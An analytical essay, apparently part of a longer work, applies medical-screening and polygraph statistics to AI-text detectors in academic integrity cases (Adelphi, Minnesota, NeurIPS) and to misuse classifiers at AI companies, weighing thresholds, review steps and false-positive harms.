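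In Britain, a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering two baby sons. A paediatrician had put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure assumes the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings might make a second death more likely in the same family. Clark later won an appeal.

The correct calculation asks what the second flag adds once the first is known. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the two flags, G for guilty and I for innocent:

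combined likelihood ratio = (Pr[E₁ | G] / Pr[E₁ | I]) × (Pr[E₂ | E₁, G] / Pr[E₂ | E₁, I])

Suppose two detectors were trained on similar data. Among essays the first has flagged, the second flags 95% of the AI-written ones and 60% of the honest ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. At a base rate of 1%, it raises the probability of guilt from 48% to 59%, compared with 99% if the detectors' errors were independent. In the 2023 experiment, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 human-written essays, so shared errors do occur. A university considering a second detector should test it on honest essays that the first one wrongly flagged.

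### Drafts, oral examinations and account activity

Evidence from outside the text is less likely to share a detector's errors. Schnell recommends preserving evidence while students work, and notes that an examiner can base each question on the last answer, which nobody can do with a finished essay. Any of this evidence can still be wrong.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why an honest student might do badly | How a cheat might do well |
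|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | How the argument developed | Wrote in one sitting or kept nothing | Asks a chatbot for earlier drafts |
| Version history | Whether text arrived gradually or in large blocks | Wrote in one program and pasted into another | Retypes chatbot text by hand |
| Oral examination | Whether the student understands the essay | Nerves, time pressure or weak spoken English | Studies the essay beforehand |
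| Chatbot account activity | What help the student asked for | Permitted requests that look suspicious | Uses another account |

A detailed version history is usually stronger evidence of innocence than the lack of one is of guilt. Suppose 60% of honest students can produce one, but only 5% of students who cheated can. If a flagged student was 91% likely to have cheated, producing the history lowers that probability to 45%. Failing to produce it raises the probability only to 96%, because many honest students can't produce one.

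An oral examination tests whether a student understands the work more directly than it tests whether they wrote it. Suppose 60% of students who cheated fail it, compared with 10% of honest students. Failing then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the probability that a flagged student cheated from 48% to about 85%.

But the detector and the examination may make mistakes about the same people. If the detector tends to flag second-language writers, the honest students it flags may also find it harder to explain themselves aloud. If 30% of them fail the examination, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the probability rises only to about 65%. Extra time or written answers might reduce these shared errors.

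When a request is ambiguous, AI companies can look at the account's other activity. If a user who asks about a poison has also asked how to put it in a relative's food without being noticed, a plan to poison the relative would explain both questions, so the second question is causally connected evidence of the kind Thomson describes. An innocent purpose would then need an explanation. The user might be writing a crime novel, and earlier conversations about its plot could support that. Account activity can also implicate the wrong person, as when criminals use a stolen API key, so the company still needs to check who was using the account.

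## Screening first and confirming afterwards

A company that reads an account's other conversations before banning it is following a routine that doctors adopted long ago. Few medical tests are both cheap enough to give to everyone and accurate enough to justify treatment, so doctors use one test to find likely cases and another to confirm them. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a guide for the World Health Organization, adopts a 1951 American definition under which a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic". Anyone with a positive or suspicious result goes to a doctor for diagnosis.

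A confirmatory test changes where the screening threshold should be. In one of Wilson and Jungner's examples, 20 of 100 women are anaemic, and the screeners flag anyone whose haemoglobin is below a chosen limit.

| Limit (grams per 100 ml of blood) | Anaemic women flagged, of 20 | Healthy women flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 2 |

Wilson and Jungner think a screening test should miss very few sick people, even if a fairly high proportion of its positives are false. That favours the limit of 12, which sends eight more healthy women for another blood test and finds four more anaemic women. The same limit would be a bad choice if everyone below it went straight into a dangerous treatment.

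### Criteria for a screening programme

Wilson and Jungner list ten conditions that a screening programme should meet. The disease should be an important problem, with an early stage that doctors can recognise and a course they understand. The programme should have a suitable test that people find acceptable, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and the search for cases should be continuous.

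Many others have since written their own lists. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 lists containing 367 principles, condensed the principles to 12, and asked screening experts from 11 countries to rate the result. The revised list is more explicit about how to run a programme. It calls for agreed cut-off points, an agreed course of action after a positive result, informed choice, and good evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

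Some of these criteria carry over to AI misuse.

| Criterion | AI-text detector at a university | Misuse classifier at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Yes, if unearned grades are common | Yes for weapons or serious fraud, less clearly for minor breaches |
| Suitable test | Possibly, for unedited text similar to the test sample | Uncertain without error rates for each profession and type of misuse |
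| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Only if the rules say how much AI help is allowed | Clear for some content, unclear where everything depends on purpose |
| Effective response | A supervised retake can show what the student knows | A block works at once, but a banned user may go elsewhere |
| Benefits exceed harms | Plausible for a conversation, doubtful for a penalty based on a flag | Plausible for a block, doubtful for a ban based on a flag |

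A problem can be important even if it's rare. Wilson and Jungner give the example of phenylketonuria, which very few babies have but which does very serious damage unless doctors treat it early. Requests for help with biological weapons are also rare but could lead to very serious harm.

The agreed policy matters most for borderline cases. Blood pressure varies smoothly across a population, so someone has to decide where disease begins before anyone can say which positives are false. The amount of help students get from AI also varies smoothly, so a university that hasn't decided how much polishing it allows can't calculate its detector's false positive rate. Wilson and Jungner saw no reason to alarm borderline patients before trials had shown that treating them helped, and a university could likewise leave AI-polished essays alone until its rules are clear.

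Wilson and Jungner consider effective treatment perhaps the most important criterion for screening. They describe a survey in which patients whose lung cancer was found on a routine chest X-ray lived little longer than those who went to a doctor with symptoms, so finding real cancers early did little good. Banning a user may also do little good if they just switch to another company's AI.

### Adding a review to the accounts example

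In the example of one million accounts, the classifier flagged 95 of the 100 serious misusers and about 1,000 innocent people. Suppose trained staff review every flagged account, and they clear 95% of the innocent ones and uphold the flag on 90% of the guilty ones.

| | Misusers | Innocent users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
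| Upheld by the reviewers | 86 | 50 | 63% |

An upheld flag from this review has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% / 5%), so the reviewers are much less accurate than the classifier, which has a ratio of 950. They are useful because the classifier has already removed almost all the innocent people. If they reviewed all one million accounts without the classifier, they would uphold cases against 90 misusers and about 50,000 innocent people.

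But the review also lets nine or ten more misusers escape. A second review with the same error rates would leave 77 misusers and two or three innocent people, so about 97% of the remaining accounts would belong to misusers. This assumes that the two reviews make independent errors, which is unlikely if both teams have the same training and read the same conversations. An appeal gives wrongly accused users another chance to be cleared, but it can't catch misusers whom the reviewers missed.

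Reviewers don't remove every false positive, so a much looser classifier can still lead to many more false accusations. Suppose a lower threshold flags 99 misusers but also 1% of innocent accounts. The reviewers then have about 10,100 accounts to read instead of 1,095. They uphold cases against three or four more misusers and about 450 more innocent people, and the share of upheld cases that are correct falls to 15%.

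### Reviewers who can see the score

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. If reviewers see an alarming score before they read an account, they may read ambiguous messages as evidence of misuse. Suppose they clear only half of the innocent accounts instead of 95%, and still uphold 90% of the correct flags. They would then uphold cases against 86 misusers and 500 innocent people, so only about 15% of the upheld cases would be right. The company would have paid for 1,095 reviews and gained very little certainty.

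The 50% is an invented figure, but lie detection has a similar problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph tests in the United States, warns that field studies probably overestimate accuracy. One reason is that some examiners already knew the evidence in the case when they gave the test, so a verdict based partly on that evidence could be mistaken for confirmation of it.

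Suspicion may also affect the person being examined. The National Research Council cites evidence suggesting that truthful people can show the same physical responses as liars when others believe they are guilty. An honest student might likewise stumble in an oral examination after the examiner mentions a classifier score of 98%.

Blind review avoids some of this. A company could remove the scores and mix the flagged accounts with a random sample of unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they see is a suspect. Nearly all the unflagged accounts are innocent, so the share of them that reviewers judge to be misusing the system gives a rough false positive rate for the reviewers. That rate is probably too low for flagged accounts, since an innocent account that sets off a classifier tends to look more suspicious than a random one. The method also requires staff to read the private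 conversations of people nobody suspected.

A university has an easier option. A second examiner who hasn't seen the score can question the student about the essay and write down a conclusion before the panel combines it with the detector's result.

### Ignore, inquire or sanction

The expected-cost rule gives one threshold, which separates acting from doing nothing. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two thresholds for doctors who can also order a test. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats the patient without further tests. Between the two, the doctor orders the test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

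For misuse, the three choices are to ignore the case, to inquire, or to impose a sanction. Let *K* be the harm that the inquiry does in itself, including staff time and distress, and let TPR and FPR be the inquiry's own true and false positive rates. At a probability of guilt *p*, inquiring is better than ignoring the case if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes:

*p* × TPR × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × FPR × C_FP + *K*

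Solving for *p* gives the lower threshold:

lower = (FPR × C_FP + *K*) / (FPR × C_FP + TPR × C_FN)

Comparing an inquiry with an immediate sanction in the same way gives the upper one:

upper = ((1 − FPR) × C_FP − *K*) / ((1 − FPR) × C_FP + (1 − TPR) × C_FN)

Take a university where a missed cheat does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful zero does 10 and an inquiry does 0.1. If the inquiry is as accurate as the careful account review, the thresholds are 43% and 98%. The essay detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 then leads to different actions in different classes:

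| Share of essays that are AI-written | Probability of guilt after a flag | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | Ignore |
| 1% | 48% | Inquire |
| 10% | 91% | Inquire |

Without the option of an inquiry, a zero would be justified at 91%. The chance to find out more raises that to 98%, because a fairly cheap inquiry would save most of the innocent students. (A university should hear the student even above 98%, as a matter of fairness that the formula leaves out.)

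The range between the thresholds shrinks as the inquiry becomes more harmful. In this example it disappears once *K* reaches about 0.77, because inquiring then does more harm than good at every probability. An inquiry that withholds a student's results for six months could easily be that harmful.

The formula also shows when a review is a waste of time. For a ban with a cost ratio of 1, and a review that does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong ban, the lower threshold is about 6%. Flagged accounts are 9% likely to belong to misusers, so reviewing them is worthwhile. If a wrong ban is ten times as bad as a miss, a ban requires a probability of 91%, but accounts whose flags are upheld are only 63% likely to belong to misusers. The company then needs a more accurate review or a milder action for upheld cases. If reviewers clear only half the innocent accounts, their review can't justify a ban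 even at a cost ratio of 1, because the accounts in upheld cases are only 15% likely to belong to misusers and a ban requires 50%.

### False alarms in breast screening

The harm of an inquiry is easier to study in medicine than in misconduct cases, because researchers can follow large numbers of patients. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results* reports that clinics in England recall about 4% of the women they screen for breast cancer. About 77% of those recalled do not have it, or roughly 65,000 false positives a year.

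The risk of a false recall grows with repeated screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly 3 million examinations of 903,495 American women between 2005 and 2018. They estimated that a woman who has a digital mammogram every year for ten years has a 56% chance of at least one false recall. Screening every two years reduces the chance to 38%. With a newer three-dimensional technique, the figures are 50% and 36%.

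A single annual digital mammogram led to a false recall 8.2% of the time, and ten independent screens at that rate would give a 57% chance of at least one false recall. Mammography therefore seems to spread its false alarms over many women, whereas AI-text detectors can flag the same few writers repeatedly. The risk still varies with breast density. Among women in their forties who had three-dimensional mammography every year, the chance of at least one false recall was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones.

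*Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* puts the false-positive rate at about 2.5% per screen in Europe, compared with 11% in the United States. Even at the European rate, about one woman in five has a false positive over ten screens.

Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, measured what happens to these women afterwards. They recruited 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms over one year and matched each with two women who had normal results at the same clinic on the same day. Of the women with abnormal results, 174 had breast cancer and 272 had false positives. All the women answered a questionnaire covering up to 12 psychological and social effects at the start and 1, 6, 18 and 36 months after the final result.

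The table shows how much higher the two groups scored for anxiety than women with normal mammograms, on a scale from 0 to 18.

| Time since final result | False positive | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 month | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 18 months | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 36 months | 0.9 | 2.2 |

Most of the extra anxiety disappeared within six months. After three years, the women with false positives still did worse than those with normal results on all 12 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only four, which did not include anxiety. Brodersen and Siersma also report that at six months a false positive had changed women's inner calm and outlook on life as much as cancer had. This claim is slightly too strong for outlook on life, because the women with cancer scored 1.15 points higher on a 12-point scale, a difference that narrowly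 missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

Other research is more reassuring. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women with false positives 18 months after screening. They found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with normal results, and seven called the false alarm the worst thing that had ever happened to them. But the women with false positives rated their current quality of life as highly as the others did, and 98% said they would go to another screening. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports lasting distress in European studies but a brief rise in anxiety in an American one. The results may differ because the European studies asked about the effects of breast screening, while the American one measured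 general anxiety.

Some women skip later breast screenings after a false alarm, which resembles a chilling effect. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screenings, in which 77% of women returned for their next screen after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false positive that led to an early follow-up scan and 56% after two false positives in a row. Other data in the same review show a fall of only about 3%, so the size of the effect is unclear.

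A false alarm that ends in an all-clear can therefore do lasting harm to some people, even when staff are sympathetic and the answer comes quickly. A misconduct inquiry usually has neither, so it seems reasonable to set *K* well above zero and to keep inquiries short.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is when screening finds a real cancer that would never have made the patient ill. It differs from a false positive because the cancer exists, so a biopsy will confirm it. The patient then goes through treatment that could not have helped. Doctors usually can't tell which patients have been overdiagnosed.

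The parallel in AI misuse is penalising someone who broke a rule but would have harmed nobody. A bored teenager might ask a chatbot for a phishing email and never send it. A reviewer who reads the conversation will correctly find a violation, so more careful review doesn't solve the problem.

Overdiagnosis can make a programme look more successful than it is. Suppose 60 of the 86 misusers whose flags the reviewers upheld would never have hurt anyone. The positive predictive value is still 63%, but only 26 of the 136 bans prevented harm. A company that counted bans would also report the other 60 as successes.

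The parallel isn't exact, because a harmless tumour gives no reason for treatment, whereas a university may have good reason to penalise cheating that deprived nobody of a place or a prize. Other students followed the rule, and ignoring the breach could encourage more of them to break it. The argument for restraint is stronger when the action is meant only to prevent harm, as most bans are. A company could then warn people for minor violations and ban only those who persist or show signs of carrying out a plan.

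### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

American security agencies have used polygraphs to screen their staff for spies, a task closer to misuse detection than any medical test is. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and considered this higher than a real polygraph was likely to achieve.

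| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| "Friendly" | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency must investigate about 200 loyal people for each spy it catches. The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight spies, and calling everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. The National Research Council found neither choice acceptable and concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

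The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, because between 83% and 98% of those who fail would be guilty, depending on the threshold.

If an agency does screen, the National Research Council advises that a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation, never a decision about someone's job. But it also notes that medicine usually follows an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, and no such test exists for spying. With a review as good as the one in the accounts example, the suspicious threshold would still leave about 80 loyal employees and seven spies flagged. Even an unfinished investigation can do damage. The Central Intelligence Agency once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended the officers concerned, sometimes for years, and devastated morale.

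Passing the test also proves little. An employee who passes at the friendly threshold has about a 1 in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The National Research Council found that many officials believed a pass "cleared" someone, and warned that this belief might lead agencies to relax other precautions. A university that stops supervising exams because its detector rarely flags anyone would make the same mistake.

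### Patients and suspects

Women usually choose to have a mammogram, and may live longer because of it. A student whose university scans every essay has little choice and gains at most a fairer competition for grades. This may be why nearly all the Norwegian women were willing to go back, and it's hard to imagine wrongly accused students feeling the same. But even in medicine, Wilson and Jungner note, mass chest X-rays began mainly to stop tuberculosis spreading, with the individual's own health a secondary aim. An AI company that scans conversations to protect strangers has a similar aim, but it has no treatment to offer the people it finds.

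The difference also affects what should happen after an all-clear. Women who have had a false-positive mammogram are more likely than others to develop breast cancer over the next ten years, so doctors have a reason to watch them closely, and the women benefit if the doctors find something. Extra checks on a cleared student, however, would mainly prolong the suspicion.

Spies and cheats, unlike tumours, try to avoid detection. The National Research Council warned that people can learn to control the responses a polygraph measures, and that the most dangerous spies have the strongest motive and the most resources to do so. A classifier that catches 95 of 100 misusers may therefore miss the five most dangerous. Reviewing flagged accounts won't find them, so a company also needs to investigate reports from victims and check some accounts the classifier didn't flag.

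Because misusers adapt, it is also harder for an AI company to be open about its thresholds. The revised screening criteria call for agreed cut-off points, which a hospital can publish without harm. An AI company that published its exact threshold would help misusers stay just below it. It could instead publish its policy cap and the steps between a flag and a ban, so that innocent users know how much risk they face but misusers don't learn what score to stay under.

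## Thresholds in schools, universities and academic conferences

Turnitin publishes both its policy cap and the lowest percentage it will show an instructor. Its detector scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and labels the sentence AI-written if the score is above a threshold the company sets. The percentage an instructor sees is the share of sentences with that label, not the probability that the essay is AI-written.

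Turnitin last updated its English detector in October 2026, and these are the current settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length | 300 to 30,000 words of prose |
| Scores from 1% to 19% | An asterisk, with no number and no highlighting |
| Scores of 20% or more | The number, with the suspect sentences highlighted |
| Claimed false positive rate | Under 1% of human-written documents |
| Test behind that claim | More than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT |

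Several of these settings were chosen to reduce false positives. Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 words because the detector was more accurate on longer texts, and it hid low scores because they were wrong more often. Turnitin accepts that it will miss more AI writing as a result. A paper that scores 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

The claimed rate was measured on old papers, so it doesn't show how often the detector flags today's students for permitted polishing. Turnitin says that Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections usually don't trigger the detector, but that text from its generative features probably will. A student could easily use both without noticing the difference. In papers of only a few hundred words, the score tends to be all or nothing because the detector judges a single segment, so a score of 100% on a short essay is weaker evidence than it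 seems.

### From a score to a finding

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors not to make the score the sole basis for action against a student. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* suggests that staff focus on results of 20% or more in texts of over 300 words, which are Turnitin's own limits. It also suggests that they allow for subjects and students whose writing is formulaic. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* asks instructors to gather more information before they judge.

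After that, a case can go through several steps. The instructor decides whether to talk to the student or file a report, an integrity office decides whether to pursue it, and an official or a panel makes the finding, sometimes after a hearing. The earlier steps can use lower thresholds than the finding, provided that someone eventually weighs all the evidence, but each person may assume that someone else will do so.

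### Newby v Adelphi University

That seems to have happened to Orion Newby, whose family's legal costs came up earlier. In November 2024 Newby, a freshman in Adelphi's programme for autistic students, handed in an essay written with help from a programme tutor. Turnitin scored it at 100%. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby to Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer. According to Oelze's report, Newby said AI hadn't written the essay but admitted using Grammarly. Newby then sent Lacombe results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

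On December 3 Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze "has found you responsible". Oelze wrote to Newby the next day that he was surprised, because he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision. The system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who rejected the appeal within two days, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough. Because Oelze had left the decision to Lacombe's office and the office had relied on him, Turnitin's threshold had in practice served as the standard of proof.

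In January 2026 Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, annulled the finding. New York courts can overturn a private university's discipline only if the university acted arbitrarily or didn't substantially follow its own rules. Justice Randy Sue Marber gave four main reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the finding rested.
- Adelphi's code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, and he didn't get one.
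- The code required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, but Lacombe hadn't even considered the two contrary detector results.
- Lacombe decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The court did not decide whether AI detectors are reliable or who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that the court had found Newby innocent of using AI. Marber also did not say how much weight the other two detectors deserved.

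They could deserve quite a lot. As an invented example, suppose a flagged student is 91% likely to have used AI, and two other detectors each catch 80% of AI essays and flag 5% of honest ones. A clean result from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 20% / 95%, or 0.21, which lowers the probability to 68%. Clean results from both lower it to 31% if the errors are independent, and the case then fails even on a preponderance standard. (The errors probably aren't independent. A family could also try ten detectors and submit the two best results, so a panel should ask how many they ran.)

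### Yang's expulsion and other lawsuits

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, lost in both federal and state court. In August 2024 Yang took an eight-hour exam that allowed class materials but prohibited AI. Four graders became suspicious. They compared Yang's answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and some exact matches in wording, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). They also thought the answers didn't fit Yang's earlier writing.

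Yang submitted a 35-page defence and had an advocate who could question witnesses at a formal hearing before a panel of five faculty members and students. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel unanimously concluded that Yang had more likely than not used AI. It based this on irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, rather than on AI-detection evidence. A vice provost who hadn't sat on the panel rejected Yang's appeal. The expulsion also ended Yang's right to stay in the United States as a student.

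A federal judge dismissed Yang's suit in October 2025, finding that the university had given notice, a hearing and a review. *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge saw no evidence of an improper motive or an irrational decision. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

Minnesota's procedure was much better than Adelphi's, but its evidence was still of uncertain reliability. A grader who claims to recognise AI writing is acting as a detector, and nobody had measured this grader's false positive rate. A match with ChatGPT's answer is strong evidence only if honest answers rarely match it, which the graders could test by comparing the other students' answers with ChatGPT's in the same way. "More likely than not" is also a low standard for expulsion, though the panel may have been far more certain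 than that standard required.

Courts reviewing these cases mostly ask whether the university followed a fair process, not whether it reached the right decision. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* likewise reports that students have so far won on due process and that no court has declared detectors worthless. The law firm Steptoe compares Newby with Yang and advises universities to let accused students challenge a detector's reliability at the hearing.

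Some newer lawsuits challenge AI detectors or people who judge writing the way detectors do. Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation* describes an undergraduate who says that anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder contributed to a writing style mistaken for AI. In California, Takashi Kato sued the Palo Alto school district in May 2026 after Turnitin scored his son's essay on *The Crucible* at 76%. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), the complaint alleges that the detector flagged boys in the class far more often than girls, and that staff also ran the son's handwritten rewrite through Turnitin.

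One class is far too small to measure a difference in false positive rates, and the boys may have used AI more. The rewrite may be more useful, because if the son wrote it under supervision, it provides the same check on his natural style as the exam essays discussed earlier.

### The NeurIPS position paper track

A conference has less contact with its authors than a university has with its students, so it may rely more heavily on a classifier's score. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track required authors to write their papers themselves, use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and declare how they had used it.

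The track's chairs explained their reasons in a blog post for NeurIPS (2026). AI text can be slick but stray from what its authors meant, leaving reviewers to do the checking that the authors should have done. It can also make it unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. The chairs accepted that some people use AI carefully, but thought readers couldn't tell which authors had done so. They also thought too many submissions looked non-compliant to trust the declarations.

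The chairs used Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing AI text is above 75%. The paper's AI score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they ran Pangram on other collections.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
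|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged fewer than half the windows in each. That rules out a false positive rate above about 1.9% for such papers, or about 18 papers in a collection the size of the 2026 track. False positives on purely human writing can therefore explain at most a small part of the result. Like Turnitin's old papers, though, the 2022 papers can't show how Pangram classifies papers whose authors used AI within the rules.

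### Smaller windows and permitted edits

A window can cross Pangram's threshold when AI wrote only part of it. To locate AI text more precisely, the chairs tested windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten position papers written by ChatGPT. With 100-word windows, all ten papers scored at least 0.7 and seven scored at least 0.9. Only three reached 0.7 with 50-word windows. The chairs chose 100-word windows, which reduced the share of submissions scoring 0.9 or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

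They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but it did flag the uses that clearly broke the policy. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

With only ten passages tested, zero flags is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26% for any one kind of edit. Even at that rate, a paper of 60 windows would almost never have 80% of them flagged if the errors were scattered at random. But the errors may cluster in some papers, because an author who polishes a whole paper with one prompt gets the same kind of edit throughout.

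*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 69.9% of the abstracts that a language model had "refined" in its computer science sample from 2023 to 2025. The chairs had asked only for local changes to clarity and awkward phrasing, whereas this study's looser prompt allowed a full rewrite. The result is still a concern because an author who types "improve this paragraph" may get a rewrite while thinking of it as copy-editing.

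### The NeurIPS thresholds

The chairs then set the thresholds below. A desk rejection is one that happens before peer review.

| AI score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Desk rejection, no appeal | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above 0.8, or had another desk rejection | Desk rejection, no appeal | 79 |
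| 0.5 or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | Desk rejection, no appeal | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Desk rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 123 |

The no-appeal rejections came to 178 papers (18.4%), and the requests for proof to another 12.7%.

Three of the chairs' ten ChatGPT-written papers would have fallen short of the 0.9 threshold. The count of 77 is puzzling because 12.7% of submissions, or about 123 papers, scored 0.9 or more. The chairs don't explain the difference, but they may have listed papers that met two conditions under only one of them.

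Lowering the threshold to 0.8 for some authors makes sense if their history raises the prior odds that they broke the rule. Suppose rejecting a compliant paper is three times as bad as accepting a non-compliant one. If 30% of papers break the rule, rejection requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 7. If 60% of papers by authors with a suspicious history break it, a ratio of 2 is enough. But an innocent author's style could raise the scores of several papers at once, as with repeated flags on one student, and each paper would then count against the others. The rule about previous rejections also affects co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the rejected paper.

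The 0.5 threshold relies on the score contradicting the authors' declaration. Permitted copy-editing might explain some flags when authors declared it, but it can't when they say they used no AI. The FAccT papers suggest that human writing rarely reaches 0.5, so a false declaration is the more likely explanation. This argument is weaker for authors who left the declaration out, since some may have forgotten it. If Pangram was wrong about an author who truthfully declared no AI use, that author's paper was rejected at 0.5 without a hearing, while an author who declared AI use could score 0.79 without being rejected.

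Disclosure seems to have protected many people. With 100-word windows, Pangram gave 62.3% of submissions, or about 604 papers, a score of 0.5 or more, meaning it flagged at least half the text. The chairs acted against 301, so about 300 papers with scores that high faced no action.

### Who had to prove what

For the 123 papers between 0.8 and 0.9, the chairs put the burden of proof on the authors, who had until June 15 to supply a version history showing the paper before AI editing, after the most substantial AI edits and as submitted. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs thought it "inappropriate for the research community as a whole" to bear the burden of making finer distinctions, and said that authors who use AI heavily should keep records.

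This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's scheme, which calls for an inquiry at middling probabilities and immediate action at high ones. But here the chairs rejected the papers of anyone who couldn't produce the evidence. Suppose that 80% of the 123 papers broke the rule, and that 60% of compliant authors but only 5% of the others could supply a convincing history. The chairs would reject about 103 papers, including about 10 that complied. The track's published policy had asked for a declaration but hadn't told authors to keep old versions, so some honest authors probably had none.

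Refusing appeals above 0.9 is harder to justify. An author whose paper scored 0.91 had no chance to present even a perfect version history, while an author whose paper scored 0.89 did. The chairs had already agreed to read up to 123 dossiers, and reading another 178 would have taken a limited amount of time. A desk rejection does much less damage than a misconduct finding, though, since authors can submit the paper elsewhere. That makes a fairly low standard of proof reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that an author already has.

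### Objections to the detector approach

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that conferences are measuring the wrong thing, because a detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, while the rules are about how people used AI. They compare two peer reviewers at a conference that allows AI to correct grammar. One writes a review and has a chatbot fix the English, which is allowed. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a chatbot and then writes every word of the review by hand, which is not allowed. A detector would rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written.

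The proposed alternative is to test whether a permitted or a prohibited way of working better explains all the evidence, including drafts, logs and disclosures. The result should be a claim that the accused can dispute, such as a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning that the estimate is weak for short reviews. Under the proposal, a conference would also fix its tolerated false positive rate before seeing any cases. The NeurIPS chairs appear to have chosen their thresholds after seeing the scores, so even with good intentions they could have chosen them to produce a number of rejections they found acceptable.

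Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also warn that a good detector can flag more compliant authors than violators, but this applies only where violations are rare. It matters little for a track where 28% of papers had every window flagged.

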